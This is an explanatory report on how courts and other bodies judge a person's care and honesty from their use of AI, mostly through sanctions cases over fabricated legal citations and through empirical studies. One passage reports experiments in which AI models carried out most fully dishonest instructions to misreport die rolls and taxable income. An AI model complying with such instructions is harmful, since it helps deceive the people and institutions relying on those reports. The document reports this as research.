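# Treating a Person's AI Use as Evidence of Their Diligence or Honesty

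## What people infer from AI use, and who does the inferring

Judges, licensing bodies, employers and schools now treat the way a person used artificial intelligence (AI) as evidence of how careful, skilled or truthful that person is. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case. The year before, a federal judge in Wyoming had sanctioned the lawyer for allowing motions to be filed that cited eight court decisions made up by an AI tool. The Massachusetts judge considered this a "demonstrated failure" to meet the ethical standards of trial lawyers, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

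The Wyoming record established that eight references were to sources that did not exist, while the Massachusetts judge drew a conclusion about the lawyer's ethics. Getting from the first kind of finding to the second requires accepting that the lawyer had a duty to check the motions, that failing to check was a moral lapse as well as a professional one, and that a lapse in one case is evidence about the next. A person could accept the first step and still doubt the last.

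The tools discussed here are generative AI programs, such as ChatGPT, that write text in response to a request. Their developers train a language model on an enormous amount of writing to predict which fragment of text is likely to come next, and the program writes an answer by repeating that prediction. It can draft an essay or a legal brief in seconds, but it doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a database.

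Language models can predict the form of a citation more easily than its substance. A US case reference consists of party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page and a year, and a model that has processed many of them can produce a perfectly formed reference to a case that does not exist. Training also favors guessing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarizes an argument by Kalai and colleagues, who trace the problem to scoring that counts right answers and gives no credit for admitting doubt. Under such scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting doubt. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. The result is fabricated citations, which refer to sources that do not exist or quote words that the source does not contain. *Who Checks the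 Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting requests. The share of citations that matched no real case or carried the wrong case's name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that last rate, a brief with twenty citations would contain at least one bad one about three times in four, if the errors were independent.

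### Four facts that people run together

Someone who hands in work made with AI may have done more than use it. They may have relied on the output without checking that it was correct (unchecked use), or used AI where a rule, instruction or agreement prohibited it (forbidden use). They may also have hidden the use, or denied it when asked by someone entitled to ask (concealed use).

*Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, involved three of these, and the judge treated each differently. A solo lawyer filed a brief that attributed four quotations to real decisions that do not contain them. The judge said explicitly that using AI did not in itself warrant punishment, since lawyers "may use such tools responsibly." But the false quotations supported a finding that the lawyer had not made the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11, the federal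 rule on signed court papers, requires before signing. That finding would stand whatever had produced the quotations, and the judge noted that a court can punish a false statement of law without establishing that AI was used.

When asked how the quotations had got there, the lawyer first denied that AI had generated them. At a hearing he said that he had run a general search on ChatGPT but that it had not written "a single word" of the brief. The judge ordered him to hand over his ChatGPT history, and three days later he deleted the account. The deletion bears on his honesty rather than on how well he checks quotations, and the judge also inferred from it that the missing history would have shown ChatGPT producing the quotations. The order set separate penalties to distinguish unintentional false statements from covering them up, which brought "much more serious sanctions." The judge suspended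 the lawyer from practice, Law360 reported in *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use*.

The lawyer in *Miller* worked alone and had no firm policy to break. The lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in the same federal district in 2025, did have one. He was supervising a colleague's draft, and the version that reached the court contained fabricated citations that were not in the original. The judge called his conduct "particularly egregious" in light of his firm's specific warnings and policies, according to *Federal judge removes attorneys from Alabama DOC lawsuit after AI fabricated citations* (Route Fifty, 2025). Breaking a policy is evidence of a person's regard for instructions, if the person knew about it, but not of the quality of their work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that Berkeley Law now bars AI for most coursework,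 while 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms between terms) said in a 2026 survey that they used AI on the job. A student who has a chatbot outline a memo may therefore be breaking a rule at school but doing ordinary work at a summer job, with the same care and skill in both places.

### Diligence, competence and candor

People mainly draw conclusions about an AI user's diligence, competence, and candor. Diligence is doing the checking and thinking that a task requires. Competence is having the knowledge and skill to do the task. Candor is telling the whole truth to a body entitled to it and promptly correcting one's own errors.

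In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) analyzed 114 US cases and concluded that many of the lawyers caught citing invented sources did not know that AI makes them up. Not knowing about such a central defect shows a lack of competence, but a lawyer who believed the citations were real did not lie by filing them. That ignorance rarely excuses the lack of diligence, though, because lawyers had a duty to read the decisions they cite long before ChatGPT existed.

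Someone can also be diligent and still fail. Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A free online lookup shows that a case does not exist, but seeing that a real case does not support the point takes careful reading. Finding out that a case was later overturned takes a citator, a service that tracks the later history of cases and usually requires a paid subscription. Recognizing a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client. A filing that cites nonexistent cases is therefore fairly direct evidence that nobody checked, while one that cites an overturned case may come from a person who looked up every reference but lacked the training or the subscription to go further. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers seldom have access to the commercial databases and often do not know that AI can make up a case.

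A person who was not diligent can still be honest about it. In November 2026 a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, as Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the team's local lawyer, took responsibility for the errors. He had also received the filing at the last minute, so the ruling does not show how much his candor alone mattered.

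The conduct rules also distinguish carelessness from dishonesty. Alabama's candor rule forbids a lawyer to *knowingly* make a false statement of fact or law to a court, so a false citation breaches it only if the lawyer knew it was false. Carelessness becomes dishonesty in one situation, when a lawyer vouches for something as a matter of personal knowledge without knowing it or believing it after a reasonably diligent inquiry, as the official comment to the rule requires. A lawyer who assures the judge that every citation is sound without checking them has therefore been careless and has also misled the court.

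Judges sometimes reach all three conclusions about one person, and then it matters which evidence supports which conclusion. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, decided in Alabama in March 2026, the judge recommended that the state bar find a lawyer incompetent to practice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The lawyer had filed fabricated citations and, after two show-cause orders (orders to explain why the court should not impose a penalty), had still not corrected them all. But the judge called these misstatements "just the final straw." The lawyer had failed to request a jury properly after the court explained how, had come to trial unprepared, and had taken about twelve days to try a case he had estimated would take two. The finding of incompetence rests mostly on the trial.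 The citations alone would have shown carelessness, and the failure to correct them would have shown a lack of candor.

### Who does the judging

Four kinds of evaluators draw these conclusions, and they differ in what they can do to a person and how sure they must be before acting.

| Who judges | What they can do | How much proof they need |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Fines, the other side's legal fees, public reprimand, removal from the case, suspension from practice in that court, referral to a regulator, dismissal of a claim | For carelessness, a failure to make a reasonable inquiry, whatever the intent. For penalties under a court's inherent authority (its power to punish abuse of its process without a written rule), generally bad faith: a dishonest or improper purpose, or conduct that the law treats as equivalent |
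| Professional regulators | Reprimand, suspension, loss of the license | In most US states, "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and the criminal one |
| Employers | Warning, poor review, dismissal, refusal to hire or promote | In most private US jobs, no set amount, unless a contract or a statute says otherwise |
| Schools and universities | Lower mark, failed course, suspension, expulsion | Whatever the institution's own code sets, often "more likely than not" |

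Courts have used nearly their full range of sanctions against lawyers for AI-related errors. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes two cases. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a judge suspended a lawyer from the district for three months, disqualified the lawyer and the firm from the case, and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the court permanently dismissed the claims, so the lawyers' citations harmed their clients too. People without lawyers usually receive lighter penalties. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reviewed at least 13 New York cases, six of them involving people without lawyers, and reported that judges were not imposing big fines on them. This difference is reasonable because a lawyer's license certifies a level of skill that nobody expects of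 a tenant or a debtor, so the same false citation is weaker evidence that a tenant fell short of what could fairly be expected.

Regulators act more slowly, and the lawyer's license is at stake. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. According to the approved summary, as relayed by the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026), the lawyer found the problem before a hearing, did not alert the court, and falsely blamed an intern.

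One body's conclusion often becomes another's starting point. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and sent the matter to the state bar. A Massachusetts judge relied on a finding from Wyoming. An employer who reads about either case can act on it without any finding. Employers and schools have the loosest standards of proof, judge the most people and seldom publish their reasons, so nearly all the public reasoning comes from courts.

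### The count of court cases, and what it leaves out

The best public measure of the scale of AI hallucinations in legal filings is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. Demir's October 2026 paper cites it for 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. By November 23 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These 1,390 cases are about three in five of all he has found. The quarterly decline is probably real, and Charlotin attributes it mostly to better AI models and tools. The fourth-quarter figure exaggerates the decline because it covers only about 54 of the quarter's 92 days and Charlotin is still adding decisions as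 referrals and searches turn them up.

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer, though Hicks reports that more than 800 of the cases worldwide involve licensed lawyers. On October 12, 2026, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 U.S. entries, of which 885 came from people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 are flagged for a professional sanction. Many of the rest record a warning, a fine or an order to explain, so an entry in the database is weak evidence that a court found anyone dishonest.

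Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use remained an allegation. It leaves out errors that no one noticed, errors that an opponent noticed but the court passed over, and AI use that went well. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 civil complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. That estimate depends heavily on method, since one program for detecting AI-written text flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as its settings changed. Even a figure well below a third would mean that most AI-assisted filings never appear on Charlotin's list. Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

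The list also doesn't show who is careless. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less, use AI more, or file more of the kinds of cases in which someone looks for errors. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files without incident, and nobody has that number. Judgments about individuals have the same problem, because the weight of an error depends on how much more often careless people make it than careful people do, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Careful people made citation errors before AI. Liu and colleagues' checking software found several in briefs that lawyers had filed in state supreme courts before language models came into use.

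Records outside the courts are even sparser. The closest equivalent is in science, where *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone cite works that don't exist. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. No comparable count covers students or employees who were marked down, failed or dismissed over AI.

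## How much AI use can show about care and honesty

Some share of legal briefs reach a court without anyone having checked them, and that share is the natural starting point for judging any one brief. It is a base rate: how common a trait or act is in the relevant group before there is any evidence about the individual. A fact about the particular brief, such as its author's use of AI, then moves the estimate up or down. How far it moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the fact is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the new estimate:

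posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds express the base rate, and the posterior odds express the estimate after the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence turns up equally often whether the claim is true or false. A ratio of 200 can make an unlikely claim probable.

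### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs and leave 100 of them unchecked. They used AI for 80 of the 100 unchecked briefs and for 540 of the 900 checked ones.

| | AI used | AI not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked briefs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Checked briefs | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Lawyers used AI on 80% of the unchecked briefs and 60% of the checked ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 1.33 gives odds of 1.33 to 9, or a probability of about 13%. The table shows the same result, with 80 of the 620 AI-assisted briefs unchecked. Learning that a lawyer used AI raises the chance that nobody checked the brief from 10% to 13%.

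Assuming that careless lawyers use AI more than 80% of the time makes little difference. If lawyers had used AI for all 100 unchecked briefs, the chance that a brief written with AI went unchecked would still be only 100 in 640, or about 16%. The chance stays low because there are 540 careful users, and an observer who overlooks them will overestimate how strongly AI use indicates carelessness.

A fabricated citation is stronger evidence that nobody checked a brief. Suppose one appears in the final text of 20% of unchecked briefs and 0.1% of checked ones, a likelihood ratio of 200. Among the 1,000 briefs, about 20 unchecked ones and 0.9 checked ones would contain a fabricated citation, so finding one raises the chance that nobody checked the brief from 10% to about 96%.

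That result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. If fabricated citations survived in 1% of checked briefs, the chance that nobody had checked the brief would be 69%. If the 0.1% were right but only 10 of the 1,000 briefs had gone unchecked, it would be 67%. The type of error also matters, because some errors get past a check more often than others. A person who looks up a real case may not compare every quoted word with the original, so a garbled quotation is weaker evidence that nobody checked than a nonexistent case is.

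Once a court has found a false citation, knowing which tool produced it adds almost nothing to the evidence on whether the lawyer checked it, so the court can often leave the question of AI aside. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a federal case in New Jersey, a brief attributed quotations to the wrong decisions and relied on cases that had stopped being good law decades earlier. The court suspected AI and spent months on affidavits and a hearing. *It's Not An AI Hallucination* (Above the Law, 2026) reports that the judge concluded nobody had used generative AI. A paralegal, told that the brief needed citations from the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court for that region), had apparently attached quotations from other courts' decisions to Third Circuit cases. The lawyer who signed the brief had read only the first draft. The judge called the AI question "not central" and ordered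 the lawyer to pay part of the other side's costs, because whoever signs a brief has to make sure it is accurate.

### Why the same citation says little about deceit

Citing a nonexistent case in a court filing is strong evidence of carelessness, because checking that a case exists takes only a minute, but it is weak evidence of an intent to deceive, because a liar would expect to be caught.

In *United States v. Cohen*, Furman (2024), a federal judge in New York, considered how three nonexistent cases got into a motion to end a defendant's supervised release early. The defendant had found them with Google Bard, a chatbot that he took for a powerful search engine, and emailed them to his lawyer. The lawyer believed that they came from a respected colleague and did not look them up. The judge accepted both accounts. He called the lawyer's conduct "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly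 negligent," but could not find bad faith. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that it would have been "downright irrational" for the defendant to supply cases he knew were fake, because his lawyer would probably have discovered the problem.

In the example, the argument depends on how often a lawyer willing to lie to a court would do it by citing a nonexistent case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lawyers prepared to lie about the law wrote 20 of the 1,000 briefs, and that they would knowingly cite a nonexistent case in only one brief out of 50, preferring to misdescribe a real case that nobody may read closely. That makes 0.4 deliberate fabrications for every 21 or so accidental ones, so about 2% of the fabricated citations would be lies. If the same lawyers would cite a fake case in half of their briefs, the share would be about a third. The main reason to think the rate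 is low is the risk of exposure.

A lawyer who files fake citations will probably be caught, but not certainly. In *Cohen*, the prosecutors filed a response without pointing out that the cases did not exist, and it was another lawyer for the defendant who reported that she could not verify them. A retired federal judge handling part of a California case admitted that he had "almost" put fake citations into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). Someone might knowingly take that risk, so the ease of exposure suggests that a fake citation was probably not deliberate, but other evidence can overturn that inference. The inference also covers only the act of filing. Later conduct, such as blaming an intern or deleting an account after someone points out the error, has its own likelihood ratio, which is often much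 larger because honest people seldom do these things.

### Why observers overestimate the evidence

People mostly hear about AI use when it goes wrong. Suppose that every fabricated citation in the example came from AI. An observer who learned of AI use only through fabricated citations would come across about 21 AI-assisted briefs, 20 of them unchecked, and might conclude that nearly all lawyers who use AI are careless. The observer would not hear about the other 599 AI-assisted briefs, and across all 620, only 13% were unchecked.

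Charlotin's public database of court cases leaves out AI use that went well. It also doesn't track all fake citations, so it mostly omits errors that people make without AI, like the ones in *Gutierrez*. The list therefore can't be used to compare AI users with other lawyers.

AI use also becomes weaker evidence as it spreads. Suppose that 96 of 100 summer associates use AI, as in the survey that Hicks cites, and that 10 of the 100 are careless. Even if all 10 use AI, a user's chance of being careless is 10 in 96, or 10.4%, compared with 10% for the whole group. Similarly, if most of a class ignores a ban on AI, breaking the ban does little to identify the dishonest students. Not using AI may then be more informative, but it is hard to interpret, because people avoid AI out of caution, on principle, because of its cost or because they never learned to use it.

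The third source of error is inferring a trait from an act. People tend to explain what others do by their character and give too little weight to the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In the example of the briefs, suppose that 100 lawyers wrote ten each. Ninety of them skip the checking on 5% of their briefs, and the other ten are habitual skippers who skip it on 55%. The total is the same 100 unchecked briefs as before, 45 from the ordinary lawyers and 55 from the habitual skippers. An observer who learns that a lawyer failed to check one brief should therefore raise the estimated chance that the lawyer is a habitual skipper from 10% to 55%, which is a large change but leaves the question nearly open. A second unchecked brief would raise it to 93% if the two lapses were independent. If both happened during the same family crisis, the second would add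 much less.

Some judges reason this way. One judge who declined to fine a lawyer over fake AI-generated cases called the conduct "aberrant" but noted that it "appears to be an isolated occurrence," according to ABA Journal's *Court rejects monetary sanctions for AI-generated fake cases*. The lawyer had no earlier discipline or sanctions, and the judge also considered tragic personal circumstances. A clean record is itself evidence that a lapse was isolated, because lawyers who habitually skip checking have had more chances to be caught.

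### What AI does to the quality of legal work

If AI users are less careful or less honest than other people, AI may have changed how they work, or people who were already less careful or honest may be more likely to use it. An experiment that assigns AI at random can isolate AI's effect, while surveys and browsing records mostly show who chooses to use it. Judging someone's character from their AI use requires evidence about who chooses to use AI. Evidence about AI's effects supports, at most, a prediction about the person's work.

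The best evidence on the effects of AI use comes from a study of law students. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students who worked without AI with students who used one of two tools from 2024. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, while OpenAI's o1-preview is a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which described the draft, 127 students at two law schools completed six realistic assignments. Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of them, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Both also reduced the time spent on five of the six. In the published version, the significant productivity gains range from 50% to 130%.

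The results on accuracy are more useful for judging care. The quality gains came mostly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Assignments written with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations and those written with Vincent AI contained 3, or roughly four and one per hundred assignments if the work was split evenly. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent AI did not add hallucinations. Because students were assigned tools at random, the difference in errors came from the tool, so a fabricated citation is partly evidence of which software a person used.

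*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarizes earlier trials in which AI improved speed more than quality. In 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave GPT-4 to some of 59 law students working on drafting assignments and found large time savings but small or insignificant changes in quality. Nielsen and colleagues ran an experiment with 206 law students reading complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The 2026 paper also reports its own randomized trial, on reviewing requests for default judgments (rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit) in debt collection cases. Its tool attached highlights and citations to its output so reviewers could trace each point, and the people who used it were faster and more accurate. The same person may check more when a tool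 makes checking easier.

One worry is that AI users stop thinking. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested this with about 100 upper-level law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author gave feedback on a draft of the study, describes the design. The students first had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo on an unfamiliar rule of property law, with one group using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other working without AI. Then, without AI, both groups answered six multiple-choice questions from memory and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's facts. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

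The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, and the group also did better on the second memo, which nobody could use AI to write, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. These results contradicted the researchers' preregistered prediction that early AI use would weaken the students' understanding. In the final revision, weaker drafts tended to improve, but some of the stronger ones got worse, apparently because the AI's rewriting replaced careful thinking. The students' ranking stayed much the same while their scores moved closer together. A document polished by AI is therefore a somewhat poorer guide to its author's own ability, which it may overstate or understate.

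These were student exercises, too short to show whether skills fade over years of AI use. They also show little about how often a practicing lawyer with a filing due that night looks up every case. They do rule out the assumption that work made with AI is generally worse.

Evidence about whether people check AI output comes mostly from their own reports of effort. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported putting more critical thinking into verifying the answers, refining them and fitting them into their work (Campus Technology, *Study*, 2025).

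Everyone in that survey used AI at least once a week, so it cannot show that AI users think less critically than other people. It does show that users differ a good deal from one another. The direction of cause is unclear, since trust in AI may lead people to check less, or people who dislike checking may prefer to trust it. The finding is still useful for judging an individual, because how far a person trusted the tool on the task distinguishes among the 319 people, all of whom used AI. Asking "what did you do with the answer?" should therefore produce a larger likelihood ratio than asking "did you use AI?"

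### What delegating to AI does to honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty directly, with 13 experiments in four main studies. In the first two studies, each participant watched ten die rolls in private and was paid for the numbers they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Someone who reported a 6 every time would earn 60 cents, while an honest reporter would earn 35 cents on average. Other researchers have found that cheating on this task predicts real behavior, such as dodging fares on public transportation.

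The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report for themselves or to have a machine report for them, using one of three ways to instruct it. The share who behaved honestly fell sharply as the instructions became vaguer.

| How the reports were made | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participant reported each roll | about 95% |
| Participant told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
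| Participant chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of lying. A person who turns a dial toward profit never has to spell out the lie, and can keep thinking of themselves as honest. They had not expected the drop from 95% to 75%, because people who write explicit rules for a machine have to state exactly how it should cheat.

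The 15% figure comes from a measure that counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, though a participant who moved the dial one notch may not have thought of it as lying. The measure may exaggerate the size of the pattern, but it does not explain all of it, because the main results held when the researchers analyzed the reported rolls instead.

The dial was assigned at random, so the people who used it were no less honest to begin with than the people who reported for themselves. The difference between the groups came from the situation, and it is much larger than most differences between people. This is about the clearest evidence available against judging someone's character from one use of AI.

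The second study's 801 participants followed the same procedure, except that those in the three machine groups could choose to report for themselves. About half delegated with each type of instruction. Those who chose to delegate cheated at almost the same rates as people required to delegate in the first study. They should have cheated more if dishonest people were drawn to machines. With only about 100 delegators for each type of instruction, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it should have revealed a large one.

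Over time, however, delegators might come to include somewhat more than their share of dishonest people. In the later studies, participants tried the task with and without delegating it, and 74% said afterwards that they would rather do it themselves in the future. Köbis and colleagues report that this preference was strongest among people who had been honest, although most of those who cheated shared it.

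Most people use AI by typing requests in ordinary language, and the findings for such requests are less alarming. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI model. By the participants' own classification, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for people who gave the machine explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A fourth study used a tax task, in which people declared earnings knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. On average, those instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person, a small but statistically significant difference.

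Human and AI agents differed far more in how often they complied than people did in what they asked of them. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions, even though they lost money by refusing. Four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% of such instructions in the tax task and 95% in the dice task. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance, though usually not to zero. Newer models may behave differently. A paralegal will often refuse a lawyer's request to invent a case, but an AI might not, so the same dishonest intention can produce more dishonest work with AI. This increases cheating without making people who use AI any more dishonest than those who rely on human help.

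No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing is the tax study, which the same team designed to test whether its results would hold in a more realistic setting. The stakes were also tiny, and a person who could lose a license over a false citation has very different risks to weigh.

### Who chooses to use AI

People who use AI differ from people who don't in ways that have little to do with character. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents twice over a year. Men, younger adults, college graduates, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs were all more likely to use language models. Any raw comparison of users with non-users therefore also reflects differences in gender, age, education,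 income and occupation.

Studies have linked personality mainly to forbidden uses of AI. *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* (Liang, Mao and Reiss, 2025) reports questionnaire results from 864 Chinese university students. Honesty-humility, one of the six broad traits in the standard HEXACO test, covers sincerity, fairness and unwillingness to manipulate others. Students who scored higher on honesty-humility and on conscientiousness reported somewhat less misconduct with AI, such as using it in an exam that did not allow it. Neither trait predicted a favorable attitude to AI, and attitude did not predict misconduct after accounting for personality. In the paper's first study, attitude scores tracked reported use very closely, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. So, as far as attitude can stand in for use, enthusiastic users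 were not especially dishonest.

Honesty-humility predicts misconduct only somewhat, which matters when judging one student. Its correlation with misconduct was −0.38, so it accounts for about 14% of the variation in what students reported. Many students must have broken rules despite high honesty scores or kept them despite low ones. However, students high in Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others for personal gain, did like AI more.

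Browsing records give slightly more support to the suspicious view. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of web history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up about 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. Students who used AI more were slightly more likely to score high on narcissism and psychopathy. The small group whose AI visits exceeded 4% of their browsing scored much higher on both, and on Machiavellianism. The pattern was weaker among the general public. Unlike most surveys, the records show actual behavior, but they leave out phone apps and don't show what people used AI for. They also come from a period when heavy use was unusual, so the findings may not apply to people who adopted AI later.

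By contrast, Dolan (2025) reports in *Personality traits predict students' use of generative AI in higher education* that curious, organized and outgoing students are more likely to use generative AI in their studies. Being organized is central to conscientiousness, the trait an accuser would expect AI users to lack. If organized students use AI more, careless students in some groups could be less likely than careful ones to use it (a likelihood ratio below 1). In those groups, learning that a student used AI should make an observer slightly less suspicious.

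All the questionnaire studies ask people about their own carelessness and depend on them to answer carefully. Dai, Nie and colleagues (2026) surveyed Chinese undergraduates about AI and dishonesty for *To cheat or not to cheat?* and had to discard 115 respondents, about a tenth, for giving the same answer to all 41 questions. Liang and colleagues removed anyone who finished their 107 questions in under three minutes, but kept people who took only slightly longer, which is still under two seconds a question. Careless answers usually make real links look weaker than they are. People who misreport their conduct to look good can distort the results in either direction.

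To replace the invented 80 and 540 in the worked example with real numbers, someone would have to draw briefs at random, find out which ones AI helped to write, and then find out which ones a person had checked. Nobody appears to have done this. The Stanford work on California complaints did not get past the second step, because the detection software's results depended so much on its settings.

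## How courts get from a false citation to a finding of carelessness

A court that discovers an invented case in a brief usually concludes in four steps that the lawyer was careless. The case does not exist. Anyone who had tried to read it would have found that out. The lawyer who signed the brief therefore did not read it. Lawyers have a duty to read what they cite, so the signer breached that duty. None of these steps depends on AI or on the lawyer's motives.

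In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an otherwise routine employment appeal, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cited cases were real but did not contain the quoted words. Many had nothing to do with the point, and a few did not exist. The judges wrote that the lawyer plainly had not read the cases, because if he had, he would have found the same problems they did.

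The judges did not have to rely on that inference alone, because the lawyer described his method. He wrote the first drafts himself, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, ran the results through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. He said he had not known AI invents legal sources and had not meant to deceive anyone. The judges accepted this and still fined him $10,000, an amount they called conservative in view of his remorse and lack of intent. They published the opinion as a warning that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified."

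The first step takes more work than it seems to, since a failed search can mean that the database is incomplete. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the federal district court in Kansas, the judge found that the docket number given for one suspicious decision belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. Neither the court's own files nor Westlaw, a commercial legal database, had a case by the named plaintiff against the named city, which left little doubt that the decision did not exist.

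### The duty to inquire

In federal court the duty comes from Rule 11. Anyone who signs or files a paper certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it, to the best of that person's belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule's official notes, which Crushendo's *Rule 11* reproduces, add that a person must read a paper before filing it and "stop-and-think" before making a legal or factual contention.

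Judges apply an objective test, asking whether a reasonable lawyer admitted to that court would have filed the document. A sincere belief that the citations were good is no defense. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same standard in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991) to a company that had signed its own court papers. One reason for the objective test is that a false citation wastes just as much of other people's time when it is an honest mistake. Another is that a test of sincerity would favor the lawyers who check least, since someone who never looks up a case has no reason to doubt it.

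For the same reason, excuses about pressure seldom help. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces an April 2026 Pennsylvania ruling in which a lawyer said he had to rush because his time to object was running out. The judge replied that the proper question was whether he should have known the citations were wrong, and that the court would readily have given him more time.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the objective test applies when the judge, rather than the opposing party, raises Rule 11 sanctions. A lawyer whose opponent asks for sanctions first gets a chance to withdraw the paper, but that chance is usually missing when the judge raises the matter. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, then requires a finding of bad faith, and the Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, ordinarily requires conduct close to contempt of court. The Kansas judge in *Lexos* followed the Tenth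 Circuit, which keeps the objective test. The same unread brief could therefore lead to a Rule 11 sanction in Kansas but not in New York.

Professional conduct rules impose similar duties. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, which covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty toward courts, supervision and fees. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, competence requires a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do, and the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. The standard is stricter for court filings, where lawyers must review AI output, including the citations, and correct its errors before filing.

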